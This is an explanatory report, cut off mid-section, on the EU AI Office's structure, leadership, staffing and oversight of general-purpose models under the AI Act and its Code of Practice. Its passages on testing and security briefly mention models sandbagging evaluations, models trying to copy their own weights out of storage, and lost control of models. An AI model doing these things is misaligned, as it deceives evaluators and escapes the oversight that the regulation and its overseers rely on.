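# The European AI Office: its leadership and its enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI

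## What the AI Office is and which rules it enforces

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the companies making general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It works under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and whose provisions start to apply in stages up to 2028. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained software that turns an input into an output, and a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. The Commission alone supervises the makers of general-purpose models. It shares supervision of systems with national authorities, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments from July 2026, moved much of that work to the Commission.

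### A directorate, not an agency

The Commission set up the Office months before the AI Act was formally adopted. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had reached a political deal on the Act on 8 December 2023. Thierry Breton, then a member of the Commission, signed the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February. The Commission presented the Office's internal structure on 29 May. According to Stieffatre, in *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*, the reorganisation was to take effect on 16 June 2024, the date the Office started work.

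The Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for communications networks, content and technology, and is subject to that department's annual management plan. A footnote to the founding decision rules out the status of a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, which would have made it more separate. Its first officials were to come from within the department, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme, was to fund other staff and operations.

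The Office therefore cannot bind a company in its own name. In infringement cases, the founding decision gives it the job of investigating and of "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". The AI Act defines references to the "AI Office" as references to the Commission, so any decision or fine that the Act assigns to the Office is legally the Commission's.

This arrangement makes the Office less independent. The Commission also negotiates trade with the countries where most of the large providers have their headquarters, and it wants European companies to use more AI. The founding decision gives the Office part of that second goal by requiring it to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI as well as enforce the rules.

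### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, can be anywhere in the world. A company that merely fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

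Some of these models are classed as having systemic risk and face stricter rules. A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights, and be able to spread at scale.

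Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

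Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the figure. For the usual kind of large language model, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, plus about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes out at:

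6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the threshold, which the model would have passed after a little over 4 trillion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and stays below the threshold. The legal test is cumulative, so later rounds of training also count towards the total.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It can contest the classification in the same notification. To do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must show that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

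The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Office's Scientific Panel of independent experts. The criteria in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and compute. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

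The 10^25 threshold has drawn complaints for a while. It is fixed, whereas high-impact capabilities are relative to the best models of the day, so as training runs grow it catches more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about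 to pass the threshold.

The Digital Omnibus left the threshold in Article 51 unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the amended Act as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. If the threshold were 10^26, for example, the 400-billion-parameter model above would drop out of the class unless the Commission designated it individually. A higher threshold would let the Office concentrate on fewer companies, but catching dangerous models that took comparatively little compute to train would depend more on the Office noticing them.

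### What providers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in full. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the Office or a national authority on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using the Office's template.

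Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights along with information on the architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the extra duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
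- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The duty to mitigate covers risks from the development of a model as well as from its sale and use. But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. How far the Office can examine a laboratory's unreleased models depends on which provision takes precedence, which is unclear from the wording alone.

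The law gives little detail, so most providers of the largest models follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Following the Code does not give them a legal presumption of compliance, which only a harmonised European standard can provide. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) noted in its October 2026 update that the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

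### When the rules apply

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, order corrective measures and fine providers. During that year, the Office held what the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies.

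Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. A new model does not get this extension just because its predecessor was already on the market. Since companies replace their leading models within months, the extension mostly benefits older products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, such as harmful manipulation |
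| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against those providers; most transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes; the Office's new role for AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
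| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The last two dates are later than in the original Act. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not delay anything for general-purpose models.

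### What the Digital Omnibus gave the Office

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. It changed the Office's role for AI systems but not the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the articles on enforcement against model providers.

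Under the new Article 75, the Office has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, make both the system and the model. It has the same competence over AI systems that are, or are part of, a service the Commission has designated as a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

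Several fields stay with national authorities even when one company makes both the model and the system:

- AI related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices and machinery
- critical infrastructure
- the administration of justice
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide

These exceptions do not extend to systems in very large platforms.

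Whether the Office or a national authority supervises an AI system depends on who makes the system and its underlying model. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models underneath it, so the Office supervises both. If a start-up builds a tool for screening job applicants on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the tool and the Office supervises only the model. National authorities also supervise ordinary businesses that use ChatGPT, because the Office supervises a system's users only when they belong to the provider's own group. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices for systems that EU institutions use.

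National authorities keep some say over the systems they no longer supervise. An authority with solid grounds to suspect an infringement can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. The Office must also notify the national authority before taking a system off that country's market.

During the negotiations, the member states tried to limit these powers. The Council's first compromise text would have required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The second, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which delegates discussed on 18 February 2026, made this optional. It also let companies ignore a "simple request" for information, though they could be fined for a false answer. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act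 frames and limits powers* described the result as a more cautious balance, since the same draft gave inspectors wide access to premises, documents and staff.

Both restrictions are in the final law, but neither takes much away from the Office. If a company ignores a simple request, the Office can repeat the question in a binding decision. Having the option to investigate also leaves it freer than a duty to investigate would have. The restrictions do take something away from people who might have wanted to force the Office to act, such as a complainant with good evidence.

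Some procedures for these cases were still unfinished in the autumn. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, commented on draft rules for access to case files and time limits in proceedings over AI systems. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, broadly supported the draft but wanted better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

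## Who runs the Office and who advises it

Lucilla Sioli, an economist who has worked for the Commission since 1997, runs the AI Office. She has about 140 staff and can call on a panel of outside scientists. But the Office can't issue binding decisions on companies in its own name, so enforcement depends heavily on her superiors in the Commission.

### From Virkkunen to Sioli

The politician responsible for the Office is Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for tech sovereignty, security and democracy. Antti Timonen heads her cabinet, which is her private office of political advisers. According to the Commission's staff list, Werner Stengg is the adviser for the AI Act, AI safety and enforcement. He also covers the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act (a competition law for the largest platforms), cloud computing and e-commerce. His colleague Silvia Bartolini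 covers AI innovation, research, chips, quantum technology and space.

Roberto Viola, the Director-General of DG CONNECT, ranks between Virkkunen and the Office. He took over the department in September 2015, more than five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. He began his career as an engineer at the European Space Agency and later ran Italy's media and telecoms regulator, according to *Roberto Viola Begins New Assignment As Director-General* (2015), a statement from the technology industry association CCIA. He was still in the post on 1 October 2026, when Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc* reported his remarks on fibre networks.

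The Commission announced on 29 May 2024 that Sioli would lead the new Office. She was already its Director for AI and Digital Industry, and Kroet (2024) described the Office as a restructuring of an existing AI unit, so she kept much of her old job. She has two doctorates in economics, from Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan. Her remit, as IHI's *Lucilla Sioli* sets it out, covers the whole European AI strategy: the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI strategy, which both promote the technology, the implementation of the AI Act, and international cooperation. She also coordinates research funding for AI and innovation work in healthcare, robotics and manufacturing. (IHI is an EU health research partnership, and Sioli sits on its board.)

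In July 2025, two weeks before model providers' duties began, Sioli gave a keynote to researchers at a workshop on technical AI governance. Her abstract, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, highlights three initiatives: codes of practice to guide companies, a tender on AI safety to build capacity for evaluation and enforcement, and a network of evaluators. The last two bring in people from outside the Commission, which suggests she never expected the Office's staff to do all the testing.

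### Six units, two of them for enforcement

The Office had five units when the European Commission (2024) advertised posts there in December 2024. It now has a sixth, for health and life science. Two units do most of the enforcement work on model providers. Regulation and Compliance handles legal work, including guidance, secondary legislation and consistency between member states, while AI Safety has the technical specialists who evaluate models. The other four mainly fund research, encourage companies and public bodies to use AI, or look for socially useful applications.

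The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists the units but not the people who run them. Their names come from press reports, event programmes and a staff directory, and some of these are old:

| Unit | Head | Date of the latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Cécile Huet | April 2026 |
| Regulation and Compliance | Kilian Gross until late 2025; successor unclear | November 2025 |
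| AI Safety | Matthieu Delescluse | December 2025 |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Malgorzata Nikowska | February 2026 |
| AI for Societal Good | Martin Bailey | June 2024 |
| AI in Health and Life Science | unclear | – |

Bailey's entry has the weakest evidence because it relies on Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024), which lists the first post-holders. That list also includes Huet, and EU Matrix, a directory of EU officials, still listed her in the same job in April 2026. The Parliament Magazine's *Malgorzata Nikowska*, a speaker profile for a February 2026 event, describes Nikowska as head of her unit.

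Gross's departure matters most for enforcement. He was the Office's deputy director and head of Regulation and Compliance. According to CPDP's conference biography, *Kilian Gross*, his unit wrote the legal proposal for the AI Act and followed the negotiations until its adoption. MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* reported that he became director for enabling and emerging technologies in November 2025. With his promotion, the Office lost one of the people who knew the Act best, about nine months before it could enforce it.

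The AI Safety unit had no head for the Office's first year and a half. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported on 19 December that Delescluse would fill the post. By then the Code of Practice was five months old and the duties it covers had applied since August. According to Bertuzzi, Delescluse had worked in digital policy for two decades. That experience is useful for getting things done in the Commission, but his appointment left the Office without a senior scientist.

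### The scientific adviser

The post of Lead Scientific Adviser stayed empty even longer. While the Commission was looking for someone, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, urged it not to pick an existing official. They argued that the adviser would influence hiring, and that good scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a well-qualified leader. They also doubted that the Commission had anyone suitable on its staff.

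The Commission chose an outsider, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, and announced his appointment in the press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates that press release to 30 July, three days before enforcement began. Abate may have started work on a different date.

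Abate received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2007, did research at Stanford and SRI International, and taught at TU Delft. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his field as the verification and control of stochastic systems. Researchers in this field try to show mathematically that a system with some randomness, such as a self-driving vehicle, will stay within safe limits. Testing chatbots is different work, but it raises the similar problem of how to be confident in a system when nobody can try every situation it might meet. His tasks at the Office include model testing and evaluation, and "innovation and adoption".

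Abate was also a member of the Scientific Panel, and it is unclear whether he still is. The panel's web page listed him on 5 November, but it may be out of date, and the July announcement doesn't mention his seat. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers, which is not the same as being independent of the Commission, so holding both roles wouldn't obviously break the rule. It would be awkward, though, because the panel is supposed to warn the Office about things it has missed, and Abate would belong to both.

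The Office's second adviser deals with international affairs.

### The Scientific Panel

Three bodies advise the Office under the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The AI Board represents the member states, and the Advisory Forum represents companies, academics and civil society. The Scientific Panel matters most for general-purpose models, because it can raise a formal alarm about a model.

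The Commission called for applicants in 2025 and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, only two months before enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), they serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. Most are academics, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations with links to the public sector. They have signed confidentiality declarations, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

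The European Commission chose the panel's 60 members for their expertise, but allowed no more than three of any one nationality and preferred the under-represented gender when candidates were equally qualified. All 27 member states have at least one national among the members. Thirteen members come from countries outside the EU, including the United States, Britain, Canada and China. Yoshua Bengio is one of the two Canadians. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

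The panel's formal alarm is the qualified alert, under Article 90 of the Act. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level
- a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class

The second ground includes models that a provider has failed to notify the Commission about. An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a point of contact at the company. The Commission then informs the AI Board, after which it may demand information from the provider or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to do either. The alert mainly makes a concern hard to ignore, because the member states hear about it before the Commission uses its powers.

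The panel can also work less formally. Under Article 91 it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its own tasks. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The agenda also covered whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. After the meeting it contributed questions to the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

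The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the members spent the morning on the Office's first enforcement actions and the afternoon on the panel's own programme, which covers evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Nearly six months after their appointment, they were still "scoping" their initial work on these topics. Their questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show that they can move faster in response to an incident.

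### How many people the Office has

When the Office opened, the Commission planned a staff of 140, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. The Office took two years to reach that number. Its web page listed "more than 125" staff in May 2026. In June, according to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had over 140 staff, including over 40 in AI Safety, most of them technical staff.

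Other counts of the safety team are similar. The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people in late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times gave a figure of about 40 in September. The differences are small and could come from vacancies or from different ways of counting the team's members. None of these figures includes the lawyers in Regulation and Compliance who also work on general-purpose models.

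Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. They may be the recruits for the roughly 40 contract posts in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), in which case they won't start until 2027. Those contract posts depend on the 2027 budget and on the EU's long-term budget from 2028, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

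The Commission wants technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff for the two enforcement units. The specialists it wants include people who can test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft, interpret how models work internally, or assess the risk of losing control of a model.

People with those skills have other options, and the terms are modest. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They must register in the EU's general recruitment database and pass its standard computer-based tests. They must also be citizens of a member state, which excludes most of the American and British researchers who have worked at the leading laboratories. The Office couldn't hire the 13 panel members from outside the EU on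 these terms either, unless they also have an EU passport.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed the Office's trouble building a team on low pay, slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities. The article appeared before Delescluse's appointment, and the Office has since filled its most obvious gaps, but the new posts don't address any of the three causes. The application deadline was 8 September 2026, and a successful candidate could wait many months between applying and starting.

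### Is it too small?

On 18 May 2026 five members of the European Parliament, from different political groups, wrote to the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not seem to match the "scale and complexity" of its tasks. They included Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, and Axel Voss, a German conservative from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. In the autumn Voss told a Politico podcast that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like, and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field.

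Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. If the Office filled all 40 contract posts and put every recruit into AI Safety, that unit would have about 80 staff. The comparison isn't exact, because some Regulation and Compliance staff would also count towards the 160. But the new recruits will work on enforcement of the whole Act, including the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus has just added to the Office's workload.

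In her June reply, Virkkunen gave the staffing figures and pointed out that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also supporting her department. A regulator that can compel answers needs fewer people to gather information than one that relies on voluntary cooperation, and a company has to do much of the work of documenting its own model. But the Office still needs people who can understand the answers and notice what is missing from them. With about 40 people in AI Safety, a few serious cases at the same time could take up most of the unit.

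### Promoting AI and policing it

The main objection to Sioli's double role concerns her incentives. The Office's founding decision gave it the jobs of promoting AI and regulating it, and both have grown since 2024. Sioli is responsible for getting European businesses to use more AI and for investigating the companies that make it. Strict enforcement could make her targets for promoting AI harder to meet.

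Huet's unit supports a portfolio of projects worth up to €800 million, according to Startup Luxembourg's *Cécile Huet*, and is central to a programme of nearly €700 million for generative AI "made in Europe". In principle, a European company could receive a grant through one of Sioli's units while another unit investigates its model.

The Commission says the two goals support each other. At a conference in the autumn, Virkkunen argued that the right kind of regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. The arrangement also has a practical argument in its favour, since people who understand advanced models are scarce and a single office can assign them both jobs, as in Abate's remit.

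The argument about trust is plausible over ten years but less convincing for a single decision, such as whether to delay a European company's product over something that might not happen. The New York Times reported in September that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, though it attributed the hesitation to von der Leyen and her commissioners rather than to Sioli.

For that reason, splitting the Office in two would solve only part of the problem. Both halves would still report to Viola and then to Virkkunen, whose portfolio includes both AI innovation and enforcement. But a separate enforcement director would have no adoption targets to protect, and could send recommendations to superiors without first weighing them against such targets. This would matter most in a case against a European developer such as Mistral, the French company that comes closest in the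 EU to rivalling the American laboratories.

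## How the Office oversees models with systemic risk

The Office oversees models with systemic risk mainly through the Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code send the Office documents describing how they manage risk, and the Office checks them. The Office is also developing its own ability to test models, largely through contractors.

### Drafting the Code

The Office launched the drafting in July 2024 but left the writing to 13 independent experts, who served as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. According to the European Commission, over 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part. The experts held three rounds of consultation, with 40 workshops and more than 1,600 written submissions.

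Nine people wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chairs were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Bengio now sits on the Scientific Panel, so he may have to judge whether companies that follow the chapter he helped write are safe enough.

The Code was due on 2 May 2025. Kroet reports in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that an official blamed the delay on requests to keep the consultations open longer. The final text came out on 10 July, 23 days before companies' duties began.

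Kroet also reported that the main complaints about the drafts came from publishers, who objected to how the text dealt with copyright, and from large American technology companies, which called it restrictive and a burden on innovation. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission, and the final chapter has ten. Ten commitments aren't necessarily less work than 16, since each contains several measures.

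Businesses were still complaining about the burden when the final version of the Code appeared. Virkkunen replied that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The European Commission also maintains that the Code creates no new obligations and only helps companies meet existing ones.

The Code gives more detail on how companies can meet the Act's requirements. The Act requires them to evaluate their models, for example, and the Code adds that outside evaluators should normally take part. The Code is not legally binding, but it influences even companies that refuse to sign it. They can use other methods, but the Commission expects them to explain how those methods satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code.

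### The safety framework

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models. The framework sets out when the company will test models during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which protections it will need as models improve, and who is responsible.

The framework must also forecast, for each risk the company measures in tiers, when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts made with other providers. These estimates could give the Office some warning of dangerous capabilities before a company notifies it of a particular model.

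The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. It sends the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of giving the framework final approval. It then reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on it.

### Which risks companies must assess

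Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident with such materials, or makes the result much worse
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software flaws automatically
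- harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health and democratic processes. But it only has to analyse the ones it identifies as systemic. One company could therefore fully assess a risk while another only briefly explains why the same risk isn't systemic.

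For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. It can express the estimate in numbers or as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". A label is easier to defend when the evidence is thin, but gives the Office little to check.

### Testing and the decision to release

The company then tests the model. Its methods must be at least state of the art and include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers should try to draw out the model's full abilities, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or extra training. They should make at least as much effort as a realistic attacker would. They also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse because it detects a test.

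Samwald and colleagues say that testers should, where appropriate, get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. They consider twenty business days long enough for most evaluations. Allowing that much time is a serious demand on companies that release new models every few months.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company can skip this step if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

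The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks it must always assess, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to add protections and repeat the assessment before it proceeds, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

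Companies set their own tiers, which is a weakness of the Code. Two companies could find the same ability in their models and reach different decisions while both following the Code. The Office can challenge their reasoning, but the Code has no common limit for it to cite. The argument for this approach is that nobody knew where to set such limits in 2025, and a bad number in an official text could have lasted for years. The Office now has contractors working on thresholds, which it could eventually compare with the companies' tiers.

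### Safeguards and security

Protections can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or initially giving access only to vetted customers. They must withstand attempts to get around them.

The company must also protect the model from theft by insiders and by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Government hackers can have far more resources, but a company has to plan for them only if it counts them among its "other expected threat actors". The chapter also treats AI models as possible insiders, so companies need defences against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of secure storage.

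A model is exempt from the security rules if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But this means the number of models the rules protect depends on how good the best downloadable models are.

### The model report

Before release, the company puts all this together in a Model Report. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and which developments would change that conclusion. The report also contains the test results, a description of the safeguards and their limits, any reports from outside evaluators, and plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the Office can see what the tests were like, and the Office can ask for more.

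The Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company must not black anything out unless national security law requires it. This exception could matter for American companies, whose government might want to keep some tests of weapons-related abilities secret.

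The Code doesn't require companies to get the Office's approval before releasing a model, so a model can be available to millions of people before the Office has finished reading about it. The system depends on companies making careful decisions because the Office may question them later.

A company normally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months. It must update a report sooner if, for example, new tools or further training make the original argument doubtful. If the company makes such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

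Companies submit the reports through EU SEND, a secure platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lists notifications of new systemic-risk models, incident reports and explanations from non-signatories among the documents submitted there. Signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out commercially sensitive information.

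### Reporting incidents

If a model may have contributed to serious harm, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

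The deadline runs from the day the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in the incident. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

No specific reporting deadline applies to a near miss, where serious harm could have happened but didn't. The Office might still learn of one if the company decides it was important enough to require a review of its framework or an update to its model report.

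### Who has signed

Kroet reported 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Some, such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Pleias, are much smaller. The firm Accexible was on an earlier version of the Commission's list but was gone by September. It is unclear why, though signatories can withdraw at any time.

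Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats. Lawfare still described it as the most prominent holdout in May 2026. The September list didn't include Meta or the large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Act still applies to any models these companies place on the EU market.

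The Office has to check whether companies that signed the Code follow it. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matches the Code, summarised in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Such accounts are useful to outsiders who can't read the confidential reports, but companies have an incentive to present their own work favourably.

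### More trust for signatories, more questions for others

The European Commission says its oversight of signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it promises them "increased trust". Providers that haven't signed have to report their own measures to the Office, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Following the Code can also count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine.

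During the first year, the Office put cooperation before penalties. If signatories didn't carry out every commitment straight away, it would assume good faith and help them comply. The Office also encouraged companies to talk to it informally while they were training their models. The European Commission limited this leniency to the year before enforcement began.

Treating signatories better is a sensible use of a small team's time, since the team already has their frameworks and model reports. It also carries a risk, because most of the leading developers have signed, so the Office has promised to place more trust in the companies with the most capable models. That trust has limits, since OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and still received information requests in the autumn of 2026.

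The Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it meets signatories and which is meant to keep companies' readings of the Code consistent. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office presented ways to monitor a released model and assess its risks using data on how people use it, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Companies hold nearly all of that data, which can reveal uses that nobody thought to test before release.

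### Learning to test models

In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Four of its six lots match the four risks that companies must always assess under the Code. A fifth goes beyond these to cover sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

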